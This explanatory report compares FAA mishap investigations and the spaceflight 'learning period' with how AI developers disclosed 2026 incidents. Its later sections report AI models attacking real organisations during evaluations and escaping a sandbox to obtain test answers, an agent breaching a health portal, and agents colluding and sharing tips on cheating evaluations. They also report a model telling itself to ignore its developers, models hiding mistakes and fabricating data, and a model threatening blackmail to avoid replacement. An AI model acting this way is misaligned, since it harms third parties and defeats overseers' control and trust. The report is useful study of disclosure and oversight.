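The FAA licenses launches mainly to protect people on the ground and in aircraft. Since 2004 Congress has barred it from making most rules to protect the people on board. This restriction, known as the learning period, was supposed to give a new industry time to develop before the government decided how to regulate it.

The learning period was originally due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and then by several short extensions to May 2024. That month Congress moved the end date to January 2025, according to SpaceNews, and in December 2024 it moved the date again through a defence bill. The learning period now ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), which was current in mid-November.

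Major industry groups wanted to keep the learning period until companies had more experience, shared safety knowledge and better voluntary standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2024). An industry committee advising the FAA said that its members who fly people "unanimously agree that the learning period is crucial". The FAA disagreed, telling Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The RAND Corporation, which the FAA had hired to make an independent assessment, also recommended letting the learning period expire.

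In the meantime, passengers fly under a system of informed consent, in which companies must warn them of the risks in writing and passengers decide whether to accept those risks. But passengers can weigh only the risks they know about. A customer warned that spaceflight can be fatal would not learn from that warning that trapped air had nearly destroyed the craft's tail on an earlier flight. Jesse Gelsinger's consent to his gene therapy trial had the same weakness.

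The learning period also has an exception that could discourage companies from reporting near misses if they want to keep the FAA out of spacecraft design. The FAA may restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that has contributed to an event that posed a high risk of death or serious injury. A near miss like the one in 2019 could therefore give the FAA grounds for a new rule, which might affect other companies too.

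### Investigations that companies lead

Every company applying for a launch licence must have a plan for investigating mishaps. Since 2021 the FAA's definition of a mishap has included deaths and serious injuries, the unplanned loss of a rocket, debris outside the expected area and the malfunction of a system essential to safety. After a mishap, the FAA usually asks the company to investigate itself. The company gathers the evidence, looks for the cause and proposes corrections, while FAA staff attend meetings, see the data and review the final report.

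The company normally has to make the corrections before it flies again. But since 2020, the FAA has let some companies resume flights before they find the cause, if they can rule out a failure of any system essential to public safety. The FAA had done this four times by March 2023.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the mishap investigation process in *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). It counted 50 mishaps in 433 flights between 2000 and mid-January 2023, or about 12 percent. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The FAA was in charge of 49 of the investigations and let the company involved lead each one. The NTSB investigated the other mishap, the 2014 crash.

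The FAA told GAO that it decides case by case whether a company should lead a mishap investigation, but it had no written criteria for deciding and had never evaluated how well the investigations worked. GAO recommended that it write criteria and do the evaluation, and the FAA agreed.

Involving the company makes sense because rockets differ so much that its engineers may be the only people who fully understand the one that failed. The FAA estimated that doing the investigations itself would take 10 to 20 times longer. Companies also have an incentive to find the real fault, because they need to reassure customers and insurers.

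But companies may stop at a technical explanation that spares their managers. GAO read 40 company-led reports and found that some described what had broken without explaining why, including one that gave only a structural failure as the cause. When the FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, to review four investigations, the reviewers found broader problems that the companies had left out, including flaws in one company's basic development processes. The FAA replied that these findings did not prove the companies' work was too narrow, because it had asked the reviewers to look more widely. Since 2021, FAA rules have required companies to look for the underlying cause.

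FAA officials also told GAO that they had never seen a company deliberately hide a violation. This is only mildly reassuring, because they would not have seen violations that companies hid successfully. In 2021 the FAA had found that Virgin Galactic failed to report that a flight left its assigned airspace, though the failure to report may not have been deliberate.

The public sees much less of these investigations than the FAA does. After SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up on its first full test flight in April 2023, the company's report listed 63 corrective actions. The FAA (2023) announced the number and described the actions in one sentence. The agency's notice about a failed Blue Origin rocket was also short. It named a broken engine nozzle as the immediate cause and mentioned 21 corrective actions. The FAA had no plans to publish the Aerospace Corporation's reviews, because they might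 contain trade secrets or technical information that US law restricts for security reasons. The NTSB, by contrast, publishes as much of its findings as the law allows.

### Rocket failures in 2025 and 2026

Starship exploded over busy airspace twice in early 2025. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that after one of the explosions, a pilot who was running low on fuel declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a zone the FAA had closed because of falling debris. SpaceX gave the government its estimates of where the debris had fallen, but neither published them.

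Vogell and Philip later obtained a heavily redacted copy of SpaceX's report on the January explosion (*Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, 2026). The company had used videos by cruise passengers and hotel guests to help count and track the debris, but the FAA still refused to release information showing where it fell.

A company can delay reporting even a very visible failure. According to FAA documents described in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, SpaceX did not immediately use the official hotline to report the January explosion. Air traffic controllers need that warning to keep planes away from debris. Flying's *SpaceX Waited to Alert FAA About Starship Explosion* put the reported delay at 15 minutes and noted that SpaceX denied the claims.

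The FAA still relies on company-led investigations. When a Starship booster failed while returning from a test flight in May 2026, the FAA told SpaceX to investigate, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The agency closed the case on 13 July, which allowed another flight that week, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

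On 15 November, United Launch Alliance (ULA) lost a Vulcan rocket carrying 40 internet satellites for Amazon (CBS News, *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites*, 2026). Within three days, ULA said that the first-stage engines had not received enough fuel, though it was still investigating why (Wall, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, 2026). ULA had little to gain by staying silent, since its customer had just lost the satellites.

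Ryan (2026) reported in November, in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, that the FAA had also proposed changes to its requirements for aborting flights and managing the risks of reentry, and planned a wider overhaul of licensing in 2027. These proposals would not end the learning period.

### Failures on the ground

Defects that engineers find in a hangar are much easier to hide. The FAA's definition of a mishap covers only some accidents on the ground. In April 2019 a SpaceX vehicle exploded during a test on a launchpad. The FAA did not class this as a mishap because nobody had yet assigned the vehicle to a particular flight, so the test was outside the company's licence. Under the 2021 rules, companies can also agree with the FAA in advance that certain damage during testing won't count as a mishap.

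This makes sense when a test is meant to find out what breaks, but it means the 12 percent mishap rate is a poor measure of how often companies discover dangerous defects before or after a flight. The 2021 definition does include events that the FAA judges to have posed a high risk of death or serious injury, which might cover tail damage like Virgin Galactic's. But the FAA can make that judgement only if it learns of the damage, and the company may be the only one able to report it.

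### Is the learning period a fair trade?

The case for the learning period is strongest when there have been few flights, because regulators have little evidence and a rule based on an early design could block a safer design. An industry committee that the FAA convened made a version of this argument in April 2025, saying that the field "remains in an early development phase". No commercial flight has killed a tourist or a government astronaut. Passengers also choose to fly, unlike people who live under a rocket's path.

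The argument has become weaker with each extension, because the companies have done too little to meet their own conditions for ending the learning period. They said they needed a base of shared safety knowledge, but when the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons in 2010, they chose not to take part. The NTSB recommended a database of lessons in 2015, and GAO found in 2023 that there was still no formal system. Voluntary safety standards have also progressed slowly, to which the April 2025 committee replied that the pace matched the industry's minimal growth. That is a fair point about standards, but it does not explain why companies could not share the lessons they already had.

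An eight-year pause was a reasonable trade in 2004. A pause of more than twenty years would be easier to defend if Congress had required companies to share information about near misses in return. Companies get more time to learn, but each can keep much of what it learns to itself.

Support for the learning period is only indirect evidence that companies share an incentive to hide failures. The learning period limits safety rules for people on board, but companies must still report and investigate mishaps. A company could publish every defect it finds and still worry that premature rules would make its spacecraft worse. The unanimous support shows that companies share an interest in light regulation, which doesn't necessarily mean they want secrecy, although the exception that allows rules after near misses gives them a reason to hide those events.

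### Did spaceflight companies protect one another?

Nobody at Virgin Galactic is known to have said they kept quiet about the tail damage or the airspace violation to avoid harming space tourism. In its public replies in 2021, the company defended its own pilots and safety record. Concern for its own share price and ticket sales is enough to explain its silence.

There is also no sign that competitors knew about the tail damage and kept it secret. Companies sometimes warn each other. GAO describes one that found that titanium parts could explode on contact with a particular oxidiser, a chemical that helps fuel burn. The company ran tests with NASA and published the results for the whole industry. Companies may also have less reason to fear one another's failures than gene therapy researchers did, at least when nobody is on board, because people in the industry expect new rockets to fail.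 The FAA also grounded Virgin Galactic in 2021 but not its competitors.

The companies' refusal to join the 2010 system is better evidence of a joint effort to limit reporting than their support for the learning period, because the refusal directly concerned information about failures. But each company may have decided on its own. The people GAO interviewed about such systems worried about revealing trade secrets, breaking export rules, attracting penalties and losing business. They also pointed out that there were so few companies and mishaps that readers could easily guess whose failure a report described. Only 12 companies held active launch licences in August 2023, so even an anonymous report could have harmed the company that wrote it.

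## How openly did AI developers handle the incidents of 2026?

AI developers can hide a failure more easily than rocket companies can, because an AI model may break into a company's computers without anyone there noticing. In the spring of 2026, models from four leading developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by the same contractor. Three of the developers told the public within about a week of finding out. The fourth, Google, waited about seven weeks and confirmed the break-ins only after a newspaper reported them.

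### Four developers and one faulty test

The contractor, Irregular, tests how good AI models are at hacking. It gives a model a fictional company to break into and a hidden piece of information to find. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and some of them attacked real organisations. In several cases a real company happened to have the same name as the fictional one.

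Irregular learned of the error from Anthropic. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a different test, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and had found break-ins at three organisations by the second. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact all three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third.

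Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, and OpenAI published the news on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta announced a similar breach the next day, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, reports that Google confirmed its own break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had revealed them.

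| Developer | Organisations entered | How it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | From Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular attributes all four developers' break-ins to the same issue. Constantin dates all the break-ins to May, but Anthropic's earliest happened in April.

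The comparison is unusually fair, because the four developers used the same contractor, were affected by the same error and learned of it within about a week of one another. Differences in harm don't explain why Google waited so much longer. Gemini, Google's model, guessed the password to one protected system and entered two others with login details it found in a public repository. Sabin reports that it stopped after identifying the companies as real. That may be less serious than what Anthropic's models did. One reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. But OpenAI promptly disclosed a break-in at a single website, where its model seems to have exploited a basic security flaw.

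Google says the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). But its vice president of security engineering said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the contractor on changes to its tests.

This position is reasonable if disclosure is only meant to help victims protect themselves, but much weaker if the public should also be able to judge how well developers control their models. Google's silence may not have spared it much embarrassment. Had Google disclosed its break-ins in early August, they would have been the fourth example of a familiar problem, but in September they were a story about Google alone.

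The developers also differed in how much they revealed. Anthropic described each incident at length and disclosed that one model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Meta gave reporters a short statement and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026).

Anthropic was candid about its incidents but also defended itself somewhat. It argued that they were mainly operational failures and listed several differences from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, most of which favoured Anthropic. A company that publishes its own failure gets to explain it first, a benefit that the four-company model leaves out.

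### What the contractor would not say

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether any developers were affected besides those already named in public. A spokesperson said Irregular's investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether this referred to configuration errors or undisclosed break-ins.

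Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it must already have known about Google. An unfinished investigation could explain why it gave no details, but not why it wouldn't say whether there was another case. A duty of confidentiality to its clients would explain the refusal better, though the spokesperson did not mention one.

In its post of 4 August, OpenAI mentioned that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers, but did not name them. Anthropic had already published by then, so OpenAI may have meant only Anthropic, or it may also have known about Meta or Google.

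The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, was more forthcoming that week. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test in which it had deliberately given models internet access. It found that models had exceeded the test's scope 19 times, and that two of these cases involved an OpenAI model. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both had published accounts by the next day. OpenAI attributed the other 17 cases to "another lab". Martin reports that the institute described Anthropic's Mythos 5 creating fake online personas, planting malicious code in a real software project and sending phishing emails to the project's developers.

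### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which prompted Anthropic's search, described a more sophisticated attack. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the models escaped an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

OpenAI disclosed the attack before it knew how far the attack had gone. By the end of July it had found that the models had reached more outside organisations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

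Because OpenAI published early, its first account understated the problem, which can make a company look as if it was playing down a failure. But waiting for the full report would have delayed the news by five weeks, and Anthropic would have had no reason to start its search in July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the faulty tests. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped its competitors find their own failures. The four-company model includes this kind of benefit as what rivals learn from one another's logs.

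It is less clear how much choice OpenAI had about whether to disclose the break-in. Anthropic says one difference between its case and OpenAI's is that its own victims had noticed nothing, which implies that Hugging Face had noticed the attack. If so, OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret without Hugging Face's help.

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details at first. Its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and publishing the flaw would have helped criminals use it. OpenAI said it had reported the flaw privately to the software's maker and was working with them on a fix.

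### Four weeks before Australia heard

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about another break-in. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

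Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach when it happened. The company found it while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
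|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have heard of the breach |

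Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised to Australians on 29 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

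OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He admitted this was a mistake and that it would have been better to send a warning with partial information.

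His explanation is plausible. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. But anyone could have exploited the portal's flaw without a password, and the flaw presumably remained unfixed during those four weeks. OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. It also sent the warning to an inbox that staff checked only once a day, which was a poor way to tell a government that OpenAI had hacked its health system.

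Even so, OpenAI reported the breach when it could have said nothing, which makes this different from a typical cover-up. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay, since nine days passed before the email's contents reached the prime minister's office. The released messages also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

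Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's record in July supports this claim, though it was easy to make at a competitor's expense. Within three days of finding the last break-in, the company had begun contacting the three organisations its models had entered.

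### Six more incidents and a new procedure

In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. The case renewed scrutiny of how openly AI companies discuss their models' failures.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

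- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries of the model's earlier work that contained such instructions.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up company earnings when it could not find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January.
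- Models exchanged answers through an internal OpenAI system, although they were supposed to be working separately.
- A group of agents uploaded a workbook to public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Outsiders would probably never have learned of most of these incidents, because they involved no break-in and left no obvious victim. Dye's theory predicts that companies will keep quiet in such cases, and OpenAI's disclosures don't fit it well. But by September the public already suspected that OpenAI had more incidents to report, so silence would have hurt the company more than it would have a year earlier.

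The October incident became public about eleven months after it happened. OpenAI may have discovered it much later, as it did with the Medicare breach, and so may not have kept it secret for the whole eleven months.

OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a possible incident, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, go on a slower track. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

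These deadlines are a real improvement on having none, but they are strictest for the cases that are easiest to disclose. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins involved other organisations, so both would probably have gone on the slower track. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on and hears any appeal, so the procedure depends on its judgement at every step. OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in at Irregular four business days after hearing of it, which shows that it can move faster than its new rules require even when others are involved.

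The Medicare breach was not among the six incidents, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. That omission is easier to defend than the earlier delay, because the agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before the announcement and publicity could have drawn attackers to the portal.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. Without them, Google could decide that three break-ins did not need an announcement while Anthropic decided that three others did.

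### Do investigations, victims or lawyers explain the delays?

Both OpenAI and Irregular cited unfinished investigations. Companies need time to check their facts, since a mistaken announcement can harm an innocent organisation. But Meta announced its break-in while it was still investigating, and OpenAI did the same after the Hugging Face attack. This reason is least convincing for Google, because Irregular had said by 18 September that it resolved all the known problems on its side weeks earlier.

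Protecting victims is a better reason for withholding details than for staying silent. Anthropic refused to identify the companies that its models had entered, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also said it could not release most of the transcripts yet, but promised to publish one with light redactions. Naming a company with weak passwords might have invited more attacks. But Google could also have announced its break-ins without naming the victims. Security is a reason to tell the victims themselves sooner, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

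Confidentiality agreements might explain why Irregular did not name its clients, but they are a weaker explanation for Google's silence, because the other three developers publicly named Irregular as the contractor. Google's contract could have been stricter, but Google gave a different reason.

Legal caution is harder to assess because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice. They had reason to be cautious, since unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, and the Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, and none answered. Three of these companies had still disclosed their break-ins within about a week, so any legal advice they received did not stop them from admitting the basic facts. Google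 may have faced the same legal risks and weighed them differently.

### Why investors may hear little

Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) leave out nearly all publicly known AI incidents, so the filings are probably a poor place to look for failures that companies didn't announce.

A company that doesn't report an incident to investors isn't necessarily hiding it. Companies generally have to report what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Three break-ins during a test would hardly affect the value of a company as large as Google's parent. A failure can be important to the public, or to the people whose data a model has taken, without being material to investors.

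Companies can still use materiality as an excuse, as Sarepta seems to have done when it left a patient's death out of an announcement. But a few cases like that can't show how many of the missing AI incidents investors would have cared about. Someone would have to estimate what each incident could have cost the company.

### The failures nobody has reported

All this evidence comes from failures that eventually became public. On 17 September, the day before Google's confirmation, the Irregular case would have looked like a success for voluntary disclosure, because all three developers known to have been affected had come forward within about a week. Google's case undercut that impression, and it might still be unknown without The Wall Street Journal's report.

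The record may also be unfair to OpenAI, which appears in it more often than its competitors. OpenAI may have had more failures, or it may have looked harder. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of past records for signs of misbehaviour. A developer that never searches its records can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. So the number of failures a company discloses is a poor guide to how safe or honest it is, unless we also know how thoroughly it looked.

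## Are AI developers protecting the industry or themselves?

AI companies have worked together to weaken regulation, including laws that would require them to report failures. There is much less evidence that they have kept failures secret to protect the industry as a whole. In 2026 several of them publicised dangers that a company with that aim would have played down.

### What executives and staff have said

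As far as outsiders know, nobody at a major AI developer has argued that a particular failure should stay secret because disclosing it would hurt the whole field, provoke regulation or help China. The closest statements are about research, and most come from OpenAI.

When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, he wrote a farewell message describing a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Futurism's *Closed Book* relays a report that OpenAI had become "guarded" about findings that AI could be bad for the economy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research. Bad economic news about AI could hurt every developer, so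 this case is the best hint of a shared motive. But an economic forecast is not a failure, and OpenAI also had its own image to protect.

Current and former OpenAI staff disagree about how freely the company publishes research on AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, described a "chilling effect" on such research and the growing influence of communications staff, according to Fortune (2024). *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that collects accounts from several developers, quotes another former employee, Steven Adler, who met resistance on a few projects. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk. The post concludes that ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety research.

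The same post cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. This incentive is specific to the company, because competitors would have welcomed those papers.

A deadline seems to explain another case. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

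OpenAI later fired safety staff who had worked on the investigation into that break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that the company defended itself in a memo and a public statement. Whatever the reason for the firings, they may discourage other employees from speaking up, but they are not evidence that OpenAI was protecting AI's reputation.

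People invoke China to argue against regulation. Leading the Future is a political fundraising group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said that New York's AI safety bill was typical of state laws that would "open the door for China", according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The bill included a duty to report incidents, but the group's complaint was about state regulation in general.

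### Did competitors keep each other's secrets?

On 4 August, OpenAI mentioned unnamed incidents at other developers. If these included Google's break-ins, OpenAI may have kept quiet about them for more than six weeks. But it may have known only about Anthropic's, which were already public, or felt bound by confidentiality.

Competitors' silence is especially hard to interpret in AI because the big developers have agreed to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A company that learned of a failure this way might stay silent simply because it had promised confidentiality. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the developers use the agreement.

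Developers also criticise one another in public. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it would have reported the Medicare breach much faster than OpenAI did. A company trying to protect the industry's reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that comparison.

The clearest joint response to one company's failure was a public campaign. After the Hugging Face attack, technology companies worried that the government might ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter opposing a ban. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. The following Monday, dozens of companies announced an alliance to build open-source security tools. The companies evidently feared that one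 firm's failure would hurt the others. They responded by lobbying and promising to help with security, but the failure was already public, so they could not have hidden it.

### How California narrowed its reporting duty

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident considerably before passing the bill. The July column below includes changes the bill's sponsor had agreed to make, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

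| Event | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it | Always reportable | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe |
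| A model first crosses a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this narrowing among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". San Francisco Public Press argues that the changes turned an early warning system into a way of documenting disasters. This slightly overstates their effect, because deception by a model can still be reportable before anyone is hurt. But if someone stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could now wait to report the theft until someone was injured.

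Legislators were responding to opponents, but it is unclear whether an AI developer proposed the edits that narrowed the definition. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, did not respond to the Public Press's request for records of his contact with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release them.

In their joint letter on the September version, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet also complained that companies might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for a report. This complaint is weak, since the bill let developers amend a report later. The trade groups objected to a possible $1 million fine for paperwork errors and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations.

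The groups also wanted the law to cover small developers with dangerous models. This would have meant more reporting, so a wish for secrecy alone doesn't explain it. The groups may have worried that one careless newcomer could damage the whole industry's reputation. They may also have hoped that a broader bill would attract more opponents.

Opposition to SB 53 would be fairly good evidence that developers share an incentive to hide failures. A report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state exempts reports from public records requests and publishes only anonymous totals, so a developer would have less reason to fear for its own reputation than under a public system. Some risk would remain, because officials can share the reports within government, and with so few developers, readers might guess which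 one an anonymous summary described.

The developers did not take a common position on the bill. Anthropic supported it, after spending $200,000 on lobbying to influence it, according to the Public Press. In its letter, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This is a free-rider problem too, but here each company would like the others to be open without having to be open itself. Meta called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

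OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation while at OpenAI, suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down" (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*).

Trade groups let companies oppose a bill without attacking it under their own names. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to groups that opposed SB 53, according to Gizmodo. A year earlier, every major AI company, including Anthropic, had lobbied directly against a stricter California bill or belonged to a group that did, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. But members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group says, as Transformer points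 out.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, even when the only evidence was of an increased risk of harm. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's. Legislators won back a few stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They kept the 72-hour deadline but accepted California's narrower definition of an incident. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

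Industry groups had lobbied hard against the bill. Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to spend, attacked the bill's other sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed Hochul to reject the bill outright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The bill's supporters courted her too, and Bores helped raise about $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

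Again, it is hard to tell whether the industry specifically wanted to avoid reporting near misses. Tech:NYC, a local trade group, wanted the bill to be more like California's, according to The American Prospect. But Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC preferred some of the original language and that Hochul's rewrite went further than the group had asked. After she signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) praised it for reducing "patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

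Companies have an ordinary reason to want the same rules in two states, since following one set is cheaper. But once California had narrowed its definition, asking for consistency was enough to weaken the one in New York, without anyone having to argue against early warnings there.

Developers' support for a national AI law is similarly hard to interpret, because they could want weaker reporting or just a single set of rules, even a strict one. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws but would let the government block unsafe models. By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including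 one requiring incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Why developers publish alarming results

Some developers compete by being open about their models' dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In a test with a fictional scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an Anthropic manager said the company wanted a "race to the top" that would press other developers to improve.

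Anthropic faced a backlash on social media, which Goldman worried would make other companies less open. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had released a model without a safety report, and Google had published its report weeks late. But openness can also bring rewards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. Customers and job applicants can use such rankings to tell developers apart.

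The disclosures of July and August 2026 also made it harder for other developers to stay silent, since each disclosure prompted questions about them. Google's seven-week delay shows how limited this pressure was. Developers could also see the consequences for those that disclosed first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that within weeks, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law, and a senator demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic responded that "the field needs stronger, shared standards" for testing. That response made its failure look less unusual, but it also invited rules for all developers, which a company shielding the industry would want to avoid.

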